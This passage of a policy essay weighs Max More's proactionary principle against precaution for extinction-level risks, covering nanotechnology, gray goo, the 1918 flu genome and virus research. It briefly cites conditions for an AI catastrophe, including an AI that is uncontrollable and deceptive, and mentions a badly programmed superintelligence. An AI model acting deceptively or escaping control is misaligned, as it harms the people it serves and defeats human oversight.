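The principle's priority for human life and for irreversible harm supports Joy's case, but its priority for immediate and more certain threats weakens it. More did not say which priority should prevail when they conflict, which matters most when the harm could be extinction.

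Finally, renewal means that refusing the halt in 2000 would not settle the matter permanently. The government could agree to reconsider if, for example, a laboratory built a machine that copied itself from simple parts, though this would help only if the warning came early enough to act on.

The principle therefore rejects the halt, mainly because of the burden of proof, comprehensiveness, triage and proportionality. Different evidence could reverse this. A working replicator, or an open forecast by disinterested experts that one was close and likely to escape, would make the threat less hypothetical and more probable. The government would also need evidence that people would obey the restriction and that it would reduce the danger. Evidence that factories could make the same products without replicators, as Drexler and Phoenix argued in 2004, would mean that a restriction sacrificed fewer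 benefits. But that evidence would support a ban only on replicators, not on the rest of the field.

### How it differs from cost-benefit analysis

Much of this resembles ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which compares the harm a restriction would prevent, multiplied by its probability, with the losses the restriction would cause. More's insistence on counting lost benefits is good practice in such an analysis. But some of his rules can lead to a different conclusion than cost-benefit analysis would.

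Proportionality sets a minimum probability before anyone considers costs. Suppose that a ban on replicators able to live in nature would cost $10 million a year, and would remove a yearly 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected saving is

$10 trillion × 1/100,000 = $100 million a year

This is ten times the cost of the ban, so cost-benefit analysis favours it. Under More's rule, the government should not consider the ban unless 1 in 100,000 counts as a "significant" probability. Read strictly, the rule could therefore exclude the cheap, narrow bans that Kurzweil and Freitas supported.

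The preference for more certain threats can also conflict with expected value. Suppose one measure would prevent a 90 percent chance of 100 deaths, and another would prevent a 1 percent chance of 100,000. The first would save 90 lives on average and the second 1,000. Version 1.2 recommends the measure with the highest expected value, which is the second, but it also gives priority to more certain threats, which favours the first. Expected value already includes the probabilities, so a further preference for certainty counts them twice.

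The burden of proof matters most when there are too few facts for a calculation. More's principle then lets the technology proceed, while the Wingspread principle requires precautions. In his lecture, More described his principle as not "inherently biased against innovation nor against caution", which is hard to reconcile with giving one side the burden of proof. He justified his choice by the value of freedom and the record of past innovations, but someone who values safety more highly could justify the Wingspread burden in the same way.

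### Kelly's continuous testing

Kevin Kelly proposed a simpler version in *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, published on The Technium. He thought the worst problems usually come from second-order effects, which appear only when a technology is common. Early critics of cars worried about exploding engines and failing brakes but did not foresee pollution and long commutes. No laboratory test would have revealed these problems, so Kelly proposed trying new ideas immediately and testing them for as long as people use them.

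Kelly also had five Pro-Actions: anticipation, continuous assessment, prioritising risks, rapid restitution of harm, and redirection instead of prohibition. He was simplifying a ten-part version by Max More, who probably then borrowed from Kelly's list. More's 2013 chapter also has five parts called Pro-Actions, and its rule on restitution is similar.

Redirection means finding a better use for a harmful technology. Kelly's example is moving the insecticide DDT from spraying crops to fighting malaria in homes. But governments did this largely by banning DDT in agriculture while allowing it against disease, so the example depends on a prohibition. Kelly argued that bans only move technologies elsewhere. The Technium mentions that a handgun ban may work on citizens but not on soldiers or police, a result that many supporters of such a ban would consider a success.

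Testing a product by using it works well when people can notice and repair any damage it does, but it is a poor way to find out whether a replicator can survive in the wild.

### Fuller and Lipinska on the value of risk

Steve Fuller, a professor of social epistemology at the University of Warwick, and Veronika Lipinska turned the idea into a political philosophy in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). They wanted people to welcome risk as an opportunity, whereas More wanted people to judge it accurately. In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, Fuller summed up the attitude as "No pain, no gain" and argued that a species that refuses to change in a changing world may die out.

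More and Fuller therefore view bias differently. In his objectivity component, More calls for auditors and a devil's advocate to remove it, while Fuller thought that errors might usefully cancel out. For example, promoters of huge engineering projects underestimate the costs but also overestimate the benefits, so the projects get built. But a finished project is not necessarily worth its price, so the example only weakly supports leaving the errors alone.

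Fuller also gave the state a larger role than More did. More warned that regulators may seek power and tend to over-regulate, because dangers are easier to see than benefits. Fuller admired the American reforms of the Progressive Era, the New Deal and the Great Society, and saw the welfare state as part of the proactionary tradition. He expected innovation to hurt some people and wanted a clearer idea of what would compensate them adequately. Compensating victims is better than ignoring them, but those who die cannot be compensated, and some people would bear risks they had never agreed to take.

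### Thierer's permissionless innovation

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer proposed a similar rule in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that people should be free by default to experiment with new technologies and business models, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm, and that society can deal with most problems after they appear. Like More's principle, this puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, but it is a presumption for policy makers and lacks More's ten-part procedure. Thierer's main model was the internet, which grew quickly under light American regulation in the 1990s. Software is unusually easy to change after release, so it is a favourable example for a policy of fixing problems later.

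### Has any law or agency adopted it?

No law or agency appears to have adopted the proactionary principle by name, although More recommended it to regulators in 2005. The precautionary principle, by contrast, was the basis of a 1987 treaty against dumping toxic substances in the North Sea and figures in the Convention on Biodiversity, according to Raffensperger and colleagues. Fuller wanted the proactionary principle to govern innovation, with precaution as an exception that its supporters would have to justify in each case. He told the Breakthrough Institute that European Union law did "roughly the exact opposite."

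Some laws nevertheless put the burden of proof where More wanted it. In 1998 Raffensperger and colleagues complained that most American environmental laws controlled pollution as companies released it instead of limiting the use of toxic substances. They also criticised a proposed federal rule for organic farming that would let farmers use some doubtful materials until someone measured damage to the soil or water.

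More might have accepted some forms of precaution. A 1989 Massachusetts law, for example, required companies to look for ways to use less of some 900 industrial chemicals, but did not force them to adopt what they found. Raffensperger and colleagues report that companies cut their toxic emissions by more than two thirds between 1990 and 1995, and that industry saved about $15 million.

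## Does the proactionary principle work when the harm could be extinction?

Max More's proactionary principle relies on people correcting mistakes and repairing harm after they happen. Version 1.2, from July 2005, recommends "learning by acting" as well as planning ahead, and compensation and repair over prohibition. For example, a company that releases too much of a toxic chemical can cut its emissions the next year, and a court can make it pay the people it has harmed. After human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake, repair the damage or receive compensation.

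The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this problem in *Existential Risks* (2002), two years before More wrote the principle. He defined an existential risk as one that could destroy the intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce what it could become. He had discussed the paper with Bill Joy and presented an earlier version at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001.

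Bostrom argued that people learned to handle danger by trial and error, from disasters such as epidemics, car accidents and Chernobyl. Such disasters happened repeatedly, and humanity survived them all. An existential disaster would happen only once, so he called it "unworkable" to see what happens, limit the damage and learn from experience. He instead recommended a "proactive approach" of anticipating threats and paying to prevent them before harm occurred. Max More later used a similar word, "proactionary", for a policy that relies partly on trial and error.

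The objection does not apply to most of More's examples, such as pesticides and chlorine. Researchers can also learn by trial and error about a replicator that cannot survive outside the laboratory. Trial and error fails only at the step after which a mistake could not be repaired, but Joy feared that nobody would recognise this step in time.

Steve Fuller, who co-wrote *The Proactionary Imperative*, thought Bostrom had started from the wrong case. In an essay posted by the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to humanity, he argued that a catastrophe was much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. He later suggested in an essay for IEET, a transhumanist think tank, that the survivors might benefit from starting late, as some countries industrialised faster by learning from those that went first. Smaller catastrophes might give warning of larger ones.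 But Fuller's reply does not address a danger that gives no warning, and the people killed in a smaller catastrophe would not benefit from what the survivors learned.

### Which clause should prevail?

More's text supports opposite conclusions about whether to act on an unproven risk of extinction. Its triage rule puts proven threats before hypothetical ones, and its prioritisation rule puts immediate threats before distant ones. Both count against acting. But the prioritisation rule also puts irreversible effects before temporary ones, which counts in favour. The Extropy Institute's first version already combined the preferences for immediate threats and irreversible effects. The November 2005 draft merged triage into the prioritisation list, just above the item on irreversible effects.

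If the list is a strict ranking, irreversibility will almost never matter. Suppose a government has to choose between preventing food poisoning that makes a thousand people ill every year and preventing an unproven plague that might kill everyone in ten years. Both threaten people, so ranking people above other species doesn't settle the choice. The next relevant item puts immediate threats first, so the government deals with the food poisoning and never reaches the item on irreversible effects.

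The wording also allows a more sensible reading. Under the last item, decision makers should prefer the measure with "the highest expectation value", meaning the best result on average. According to the opening summary, measures should be in proportion to both the probability and the magnitude of the effects. On this reading, the other priorities are shortcuts to the best expected result, and decision makers should drop them when they would lead to a worse one.

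Proven threats usually deserve priority because many suspected dangers turn out to be false, and because people can usually act later if the evidence of danger grows stronger. The second reason does not apply to extinction. Irreversibility should therefore prevail over triage and immediacy when there is some evidence of the danger and a measure would reduce it. If the measure would not reduce the danger, triage should prevail, because the money would do more good against a proven disease.

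A restriction would still have to satisfy More's proportionality rule, which sets no figure for a "significant" probability. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defended a rule that could supply one: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. Suppose that a government takes precautions against a 1 percent chance of 1,000 deaths, which is 10 deaths on average. To treat the death of all 8 billion people by the same standard, it would have to act on a probability of

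10 / 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 800 million

Price's rule stops a government from dismissing extinction just because it is unlikely. Applied mechanically, however, it would make almost any imaginable catastrophe "significant".

### What could count as proof?

Max More put the burden of proof on those who want a restriction. If only direct proof counts, they can't demonstrate that a technology would cause extinction until it is too late. Bostrom wrote that waiting for such a demonstration was not an option "because it might itself be the end". Under the same standard, opponents of a restriction couldn't meet the burden either, because no experiment can show that a replicator will never escape.

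But people can get evidence about a catastrophe without causing one, and Bostrom's paper contains three examples:

- **Calculation.** The first atomic test could not have set fire to the atmosphere, as some physicists had feared, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because people have to decide using the probabilities they have. Physicists could study the danger on paper before the test.
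- **Natural experiments.** Some people have speculated that a particle accelerator could destroy the planet. Cosmic rays already produce collisions with far higher energy densities than the accelerators of 2002 did, which is good evidence of safety, though Bostrom noted that something other than energy density might matter.
- **Related accidents.** Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. It does not affect humans, but scientists suspected that a similar change could make smallpox deadlier.

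More's burden of proof can therefore work for extinction if this kind of evidence counts. The amount of evidence required should depend on how bad each mistake would be. A Daily Maverick (2019) column compared precaution to imprisoning people "upon mere suspicion", and argued that the accuser should have to prove the case, as in a criminal trial. Criminal courts demand strong proof because convicting an innocent person is considered much worse than freeing a guilty one. If it is ten times worse, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. With extinction, the worse mistake is to let the dangerous technology go ahead, so the same reasoning supports a much lower standard of proof.

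### What would a year's delay have to achieve?

How much lower can be worked out from invented numbers. Suppose that a technology would save 20 million lives a year, about a third of all deaths worldwide, and that a one-year delay would lose those lives. Suppose also that 8 billion people are alive and that the delay lowers the probability of extinction by *d*. On average, the delay saves more lives than it costs if

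*d* × 8,000,000,000 > 20,000,000

or *d* > 0.0025, which is 0.25 percentage points. Lowering the risk from 5 percent to 4.7 percent would save 24 million lives on average, 4 million more than the delay cost. Lowering it only to 4.8 percent would save 16 million, so the delay would cost more than it saved.

If a year's delay removed the danger completely, a 0.25 percent chance of extinction would be enough to justify it, compared with the 91 percent chance of guilt in the courtroom example. The threshold changes with the assumptions:

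| Assumption | Reduction in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 20 million lives lost, 8 billion people at stake | 0.25 percentage points |
| The technology would have prevented all 60 million or so deaths that year | 0.75 percentage points |
| Other research would save half of the 20 million anyway | 0.125 percentage points |
| 80 billion future lives also count, equally with present ones | 0.023 percentage points |
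| 800 billion future lives also count, equally with present ones | 0.0025 percentage points |
| The delay lasts 40 years, and only the present 8 billion count | 10 percentage points |

The second row is the case most favourable to an argument More made in an online debate in January 2026. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that he stressed the risk of not using artificial general intelligence, because everyone alive is dying of ageing and it could help. But even if a technology would end all death, delaying it by a year would add one year's deaths. The argument is much stronger against a long ban, as the last row shows. Joy wanted to give up some technologies indefinitely, so if only people now alive count, the reduction in risk would have to be large.

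The third row concerns substitutes. In his 2005 lecture, More advised anyone thinking of relinquishing a technology to ask what people would do instead, and warned that the results might be worse, though they might also be better. In *Removing the pressure to rush*, the futurist David Wood (2026) argued that experiments on rejuvenating middle-aged mice could make AI safer, because people who expected longer lives from other research would be less desperate for advanced AI. Wood works part-time for the organisation behind the experiments, but his reasoning is sound, because a delay does less harm if people can get the benefit another way.

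Future generations make the biggest difference. Bostrom noted that counting them multiplies the harm of an existential disaster by a factor that depends on how much people discount the future. For example, someone who gives a future life a tenth of the weight of a present one would count 800 billion future lives as 80 billion present ones.

If everyone resumes work after a year's delay with the same knowledge and safeguards, *d* is zero and 20 million people have died for no benefit, no matter how many future lives count. A delay could also raise the risk if only responsible people obeyed it, as More expected of a ban. An increase of 0.1 percentage points would add 8 million expected deaths to the 20 million, or 808 million if 800 billion future lives counted too.

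People may not know whether a delay would help. Suppose it has a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk by 0.5 percentage points and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. The average reduction of 0.1 points is too little to justify the delay if only people alive today matter, but more than enough if 80 billion future lives count equally. People who agree on all the facts can therefore still disagree about the delay because they weigh future lives differently.

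### The risks of restriction

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that restrictions carry risks too. According to Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics programme at the University of Texas, he suspects that supporters of the precautionary principle suffer from loss aversion, people's tendency to dislike losses more than they enjoy gains. In his view, they notice the harm a technology might do but play down the benefits that controls would prevent. Econlib (2007) linked More's principle to the same concern with unseen losses, and pointed out that losing progress people never see is as real a harm as visible damage. These are good reasons to include the 20 million lives in the calculation, but they aren't evidence that extinction is unlikely, and extinction would take away the benefits too.

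Bostrom thought that a restriction that permanently stopped technological progress could itself be an existential disaster, because humanity would never reach its potential. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that defining existential disaster this way relies on utilitarian and transhumanist values that most people do not share. Someone content with present technology could consider a permanent halt a serious loss, but nothing like extinction.

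In his lecture, More said that "regulation itself brings risks" and would help least with military and terrorist uses of nanotechnology, since no terrorist would submit a device to a regulator for approval. He also warned that global regulation could impose the most restrictive policies on everyone. His argument about terrorists is strong for deliberate attacks but does not apply to accidents, because a law-abiding company would submit its design, and its mistake could be as deadly as an attack.

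More returned to catastrophic risk in a 2023 essay on AI, which contrasted "existential risk" with "existential opportunity". In *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) replied that regulators should allow errors where the harm is local, since people can learn from them, but not where the result could be global "ruin". In a comment on Wood's article, More denied that he wanted to rush ahead without safety measures. He said that the proactionary principle starts with a presumption in favour of innovation but also helps people decide how much caution is reasonable, and that several of his proposals would slow AI down compared with doing nothing. He wanted to hold developers accountable through liability, product recalls and insurance, and feared that a central regulator would come to be controlled by the companies it supervised.

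More's proposals would deal with many ordinary harms. But liability is a weak deterrent against extinction, because no court would be left to award damages and a company can't lose more than it owns. A recall is useless if the product can copy itself or resist being withdrawn. Insurance could work before any harm occurs, but only if insurers could price the risk sensibly.

Wood and More also discussed how to estimate the probability of disaster. More's essay had quoted a list of eight conditions for an AI catastrophe, including that the AI is uncontrollable, deceptive and able to improve itself, and had explained how to multiply their probabilities. If each condition has a 50 percent chance, independently of the others, the chance that all eight hold is

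0.5⁸ = 1/256

or about 0.4 percent. Wood objected that catastrophe could happen in several ways, so people should add probabilities instead. Four separate routes with a 0.4 percent chance each would give a total of about 1.6 percent. Multiplying is correct for the steps along one route, provided that each probability takes account of the earlier steps, and adding is approximately correct for separate routes. More admitted to having been uneasy about multiplying and agreed that adding made sense for the full range of AI risks. Even 0.4 percent is above the 0.25 percent threshold, though a delay would have to remove most of that risk to break even.

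### Precaution only against ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and four co-authors apply the principle only where the harm could be systemic and irreversible, such as human extinction, which they call "ruin". In those cases, they require anyone who proposes an action suspected of severe public harm to show with "scientific near-certainty" that it is safe. Their rule would not cover a pesticide that might poison one river, so it avoids much of More's complaint about stopping ordinary progress.

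They treat ruin separately because small risks accumulate. If an experiment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending civilisation, its benefits might seem to justify it. But after 693 such experiments, the chance of survival is

0.999⁶⁹³ ≈ 0.5

Deciding case by case could therefore lead to a series of experiments that is as likely as not to end in disaster, and More's principle has no rule against this.

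Taleb and colleagues go too far when they argue that cost-benefit analysis does not apply because the harm from ruin may be infinite. If it is, any chance of preventing ruin justifies any ban, as in Pascal's wager. But a ban might also cause ruin, for example by stopping the development of a vaccine that humanity later needed. If both choices risk infinite harm, the calculation gives no reason to prefer either.

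People also struggle to agree on which technologies threaten ruin. Taleb and colleagues wanted severe limits on genetically modified organisms but thought the possible harm from nuclear energy was more limited and better understood. Max More cited genetically modified crops as a benefit that precaution could take away from hungry people. Both sides could accept a rule against ruin and still disagree about these crops.

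Large finite numbers create a milder version of the problem with infinity. If 800 billion future lives count equally with the present 8 billion, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion is worth 808 lives on average. Anyone could then invent an improbable catastrophe and demand a ban. More's insistence on significant probability would prevent this, but it would also exclude real dangers that are improbable. A better requirement is evidence that the ban would lower the risk. Someone who guesses that a ban has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving humanity usually can't rule out an equal chance that it would destroy humanity, and the two guesses cancel out. Unlike an invented catastrophe, the mousepox accident gives a reason to expect danger in one direction.

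Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, Maxipok, that takes both kinds of danger into account. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Maximin, by contrast, is based only on the worst case. Some physical theories allow for a sudden collapse of the vacuum of space that would destroy everything. If nobody can rule this out, Bostrom joked, maximin implies that everyone should start partying, because the worst case is extinction whatever they do.

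William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue in Forethought's *Against Maxipok* that Maxipok is too simple because it treats most futures as either almost worthless or almost ideal. They think the values and institutions that become permanent this century could greatly affect where the future falls between those extremes. If they are right, a ban enforced by a permanent world police force could prevent extinction and still leave the future much worse than it might have been.

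### Differential technological development

Bostrom doubted that anyone could stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, especially if it needed no rare materials or large factories. A ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer may work well enough with imperfect enforcement, but a single breach of a ban on replicators that can live in nature could be fatal. He thought people had more influence over the order in which technologies arrive, so he proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and hastening beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted to do more work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective gear, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible. According to the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), the idea has recently attracted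 particular interest in connection with synthetic biology and superintelligent AI.

An illustration shows why the order matters. Suppose that a dangerous replicator will arrive in 10 years and a reliable defence in 16, and that each year between them carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. The total risk is

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 5.9 percent

If people delay the replicator by two years and bring the defence forward by two years, the gap between them shrinks to two years and the risk to 2 percent. A general halt that delays both by five years leaves the gap at six years and the risk at 5.9 percent. It would also lead to 100 million deaths, at the 20 million per year of delay assumed earlier. A halt would help only if people could work on the defence in the meantime, or used the time to agree on controls.

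Differential development combines ideas from both sides of the dispute. It slows particular dangerous technologies, which is close to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, and hastens defences, as Kurzweil and More wanted. It differs from More's principle by allowing people to slow a technology before its danger is proven, and from Joy's position by treating more technology as part of the solution.

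Its main difficulty is that the same research often helps both attack and defence. The mousepox researchers were trying to control a pest, but they published a result that could help someone make a weapon. Bostrom considered developments that help attack and defence equally to be neutral, or advantageous if "countries we identify as responsible" make them, but rival countries would each identify themselves as responsible.

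The policy can also require force. Bostrom imagined that a laboratory had built the first assembler, that designs for dangerous replicators were already on the internet, and that a defence was much harder to build. He wanted countries to temporarily limit the uses of assemblers and monitor them closely. If a country refused to join and could not be persuaded, he thought a pre-emptive attack could be justified, with compensation for its people where appropriate. He restricted this to cases where inaction would probably lead to existential catastrophe. But a government could overestimate the danger and start an unnecessary war, and Bostrom counted all-out nuclear war as an existential risk.

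Even without force, somebody has to predict which technologies will protect people. In 2002 Bostrom favoured getting superintelligence early, because it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period before defences against replicators were ready. Yet in the same paper he listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity could become extinct. He reasoned that people would have to face this danger eventually. That reasoning supports getting superintelligence early only if waiting would not make it safer.

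## What has become of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics since 2000?

Bostrom's advice to hasten some technologies and delay others depends on people being able to predict roughly what is coming and in what order. Joy's essay provides a test because it contains four dated forecasts. The two about nanotechnology failed, while the two about computers and robots, which run until 2030, have done much better so far.

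| Joy's forecast in April 2000 | The position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Molecular electronics becomes "enormously lucrative" within the decade | Wrong: it is still laboratory research |
| The breakthrough to assemblers is "quite likely" within 20 years | Wrong: nobody has publicly demonstrated an assembler |
| Mass-produced machines are a million times as powerful as personal computers by 2030 | Roughly true already of chips made for AI, but not of ordinary processors |
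| An intelligent robot is possible by 2030 | Software can do much skilled intellectual work, but a robot body is a separate problem |

### Faster computers without molecular electronics

Until 1999 Joy expected silicon chips to reach physical limits around 2010. He then decided that molecular electronics would replace them and keep computers improving for another 30 years.

Manufacturers kept shrinking silicon transistors and found new shapes for them instead of switching to molecular electronics. In 2001 Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, reported transistors made from single molecules, but an inquiry found the next year that he had falsified data. Research on single-molecule electronics continues but has not produced a large industry. Nanotechnology attracted the investment that Joy expected molecular electronics to bring, but mainly from governments. The United States launched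 its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 and spent most of the funds on materials, electronics and medicine, not on assemblers.

Joy's forecast for computing power is harder to score, because it depends on which computers one counts. At one doubling every 18 months, the improvement over the 320 months from April 2000 to December 2026 should be

2^(320/18) ≈ 225,000

A fast personal computer in 2000 could do at most a few billion calculations a second. The main processor of a good desktop computer now does very roughly a thousand times as many, and a top graphics card, at about 100 trillion a second, does tens of thousands of times as many. Only chips built for AI come close to a million times as many. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, does more than two quadrillion calculations a second, though with shorter, less precise numbers.

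Joy was roughly right about computing power, but for the wrong reason. Much of the gain came from silicon chips that do many simple calculations at once, which happens to suit AI very well.

### Smalley against Drexler

The chemist Richard Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules, and campaigned for government spending on nanotechnology. But in *Scientific American* in September 2001, he argued that Drexler's assemblers were physically impossible. To build something atom by atom, an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms near the point where a reaction happens. Smalley thought that because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they carried.

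Drexler answered in an open letter in 2003. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it that December with three further letters, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. He said he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would hold reactive molecules in the right position and let them react. The atoms in each molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so nothing has to grip them one by one. Enzymes and ribosomes, the cell's own molecular machines, also work without fingers.

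Smalley then changed his argument. He agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry, but said they work only in water. Living things cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon, so an assembler with enzyme-like tools could not build a radio or a laser. An assembler that worked without water would need "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

Drexler replied that he had in mind a factory with computers, conveyors and positioning devices, but no enzymes, living cells or swarms of "roaming, replicating nanobots". He said that moving the molecules mechanically would keep apart those that should not react, and would allow about a million reliable steps a second. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, but rarely the one you want, just as you can't make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He expected the list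 of reactions that would work reliably to be "very, very short".

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's claim about water was also too strong, because chemists carry out precise reactions in many other liquids, and some enzymes work in them. In a June 2004 letter, reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that some scientists endorsed Smalley's conclusions, but none would endorse the claim about water. Smalley's objection about the short list was stronger, because only experiments could answer it. Drexler's figures for speed and reliability were calculations, and he admitted that a factory would take a long engineering effort in several stages.

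Smalley and Drexler also worried about how their argument would affect the public. Smalley thought talk of dangers threatened support for nanotechnology, and Baum named Joy's essay as a notable example. Drexler thought false reassurance would backfire, and that a country that failed to develop molecular manufacturing would in effect be disarming unilaterally.

Events since then favour Smalley on the practical question, though they do not show that assemblers are impossible. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, sided with Drexler and predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would be helping to overcome poverty and disease, which has not happened. Scientists can build with atomic precision only in limited ways. Special microscopes can push single atoms into place on a surface, and in 1989 IBM researchers used one to spell the company's name with 35 xenon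 atoms. The process is slow. At one atom a second, a replicator of a billion atoms, the size Drexler assumed in 1986, would take almost 32 years to build, whereas he calculated that it would copy itself in 17 minutes.

Progress has been faster with biological molecules. Researchers can fold DNA into chosen shapes and design new proteins by computer. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on protein design. Drexler listed protein engineering as a possible route to molecular manufacturing in his 2003 letter, so he can fairly count this as progress. But most of these molecules work in water, as Smalley would have expected, and they do not build copies of themselves.

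### How fast could gray goo spread?

Robert Freitas made the first detailed estimate within weeks of Joy's essay. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, assumed a replicator of about 70 million atoms that could digest any living thing and copy itself in 100 seconds. One such machine would weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. By the time its descendants had used up the carbon in the living world, they would weigh about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. That is growth by a factor of 7 × 10³², or about 109 doublings:

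109 × 100 seconds = 10,900 seconds

The whole process would take about three hours, not counting travel. Replicators drifting at ten metres a second would need a month to cover the Earth from one place, but only about 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced places.

Heat sets a stricter limit. Freitas estimated that the replicators would give off 100 million joules for every kilogram they built, and about 5 × 10²³ joules in consuming the living world. The Earth would have to radiate this into space. A planet 4°C warmer than usual radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more, so replicators that caused no more warming than that would need

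5 × 10²³ / 10¹⁶ = 5 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 19 months, which Freitas rounded to 20. Faster replicators would produce more heat, and satellites could detect them sooner.

Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would give early warning in every case he examined, but his figures for airborne replicators suggest that the warning could be short. This "gray dust" would live on sunlight and the carbon in the air. Starting from one machine, it would block 1 percent of sunlight, about the least that instruments could detect, after 1.85 days. It would block all sunlight about 3.5 hours later. Freitas thought dust monitors might eventually detect a hundred-millionth of the final amount, which by the same arithmetic would extend the warning to about 14 hours. He proposed clearing the air with fine nets carried by robots that could not replicate, but one sweep would take a day, and someone would have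 to build the robots and place them around the world beforehand.

The computer scientist Hal Finney had several criticisms of Freitas's paper, but in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000) he thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often dealt in generalities. The numbers show how fast an imaginary machine could spread, not how likely anyone is to build it. Joy feared that gray goo could come from "a simple laboratory accident", but Freitas thought that a machine able to eat the living world would take a long and deliberate effort, and was very unlikely to arise by accident alone.

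He nevertheless called for an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and replicate by themselves. Software simulations could continue, and biological work could continue under existing rules. The proposal was an example of what Kurzweil called fine-grained relinquishment. Like Kurzweil and More before them, Freitas and Merkle later argued in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that trying to block the whole field would make the world more dangerous.

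*Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) reports that Joy's essay introduced many watchdog groups to the dangers it described, and that one of them, the ETC Group, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. Governments went on funding the research. Gray goo is absent because assemblers have proved too hard to build, not because anyone relinquished the field.

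Drexler said in 2004 that he wished he "had never used the term 'gray goo'", because the fears it aroused had hindered research on ordinary nanotechnology. That July the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, judged self-replicating machines too distant to concern regulators. More than 22 years later, that judgement looks more accurate than Joy's forecast.

### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005 American scientists reported that they had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918–19, and the government put its full genome online. Joy and Kurzweil, who had been arguing with each other for five years, together attacked the decision to publish the genome in *The New York Times*. They called publication "extremely foolish" and the genome "essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction" (quoted in Boing Boing, 2005).

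Kurzweil and Joy (2005), in *A recipe for destruction*, thought the genome more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb, because making a virus requires no plutonium or enriched uranium. The virus could also kill tens of millions of people, or by some estimates hundreds of millions, whereas a bomb in a modern city might kill one million. They did not want the research to stop, but suggested that scientists could publish particular findings about what made the virus so deadly and share the full genome only with colleagues who gave suitable security assurances. They also called for international agreements on such publications and a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses.

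Kurzweil and Joy were closer to agreement in the article than they had been in 2000. Kurzweil's examples of fine-grained relinquishment that year had limited only what people built, but in the article he accepted that some knowledge in biology should be limited too. Joy proposed limiting one specific piece of knowledge rather than the whole field.

The scientists and journals had considered the risk. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the journal *Science* consulted three government health officials, and that the health secretary, Michael Leavitt, then insisted at the last minute on a review by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. American Scientist's *The Fear of the Known* reports that these late doubts nearly prevented publication. The board unanimously endorsed publication.

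Two senior health officials, Fauci and Gerberding (2005), defended the decision in *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus*. They wrote that the techniques were not new and that anyone with "the will and means" could already use them. The bird flu then spreading in Asia had five of the ten genetic changes that they associated with human-to-human transmission in the 1918 virus, so the work could help scientists watch for a new pandemic. They also called a worldwide ban on such research "impossible and counterproductive", but this did not answer Kurzweil and Joy, who had asked for limits on one genome, not a ban on research.

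There is no known case of anyone using the genome in an attack. Researchers did learn from the virus, and *Reconstruction of the 1918 Influenza Virus* describes the results as important for preventing and controlling pandemics. But 21 quiet years are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If the chance of an attack were 1 percent a year, the chance of seeing none in that time would still be

0.99²¹ ≈ 0.81

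or 81 percent. An attack that killed 50 million people would, at 1 percent a year, cost 500,000 lives a year on average.

The Covid-19 pandemic showed how openness can help defence. Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome in January 2020, companies began designing vaccines within days, and regulators authorised the first ones that December. By then about 1.5 million people had died by official counts. Secrecy would have protected nobody, because the coronavirus was already infecting people when its genome was published. The 1918 virus is only partly comparable, because it was no longer circulating when scientists recreated it.

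### Pauses in virus research

Biologists faced a similar choice in 2011. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had modified bird flu so that it could spread through the air between mammals, and they submitted their results to *Science* and *Nature*. This time the advisory board voted unanimously against publishing the papers in full. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board thought the likely benefits for medicine and public health did not justify the security risk.

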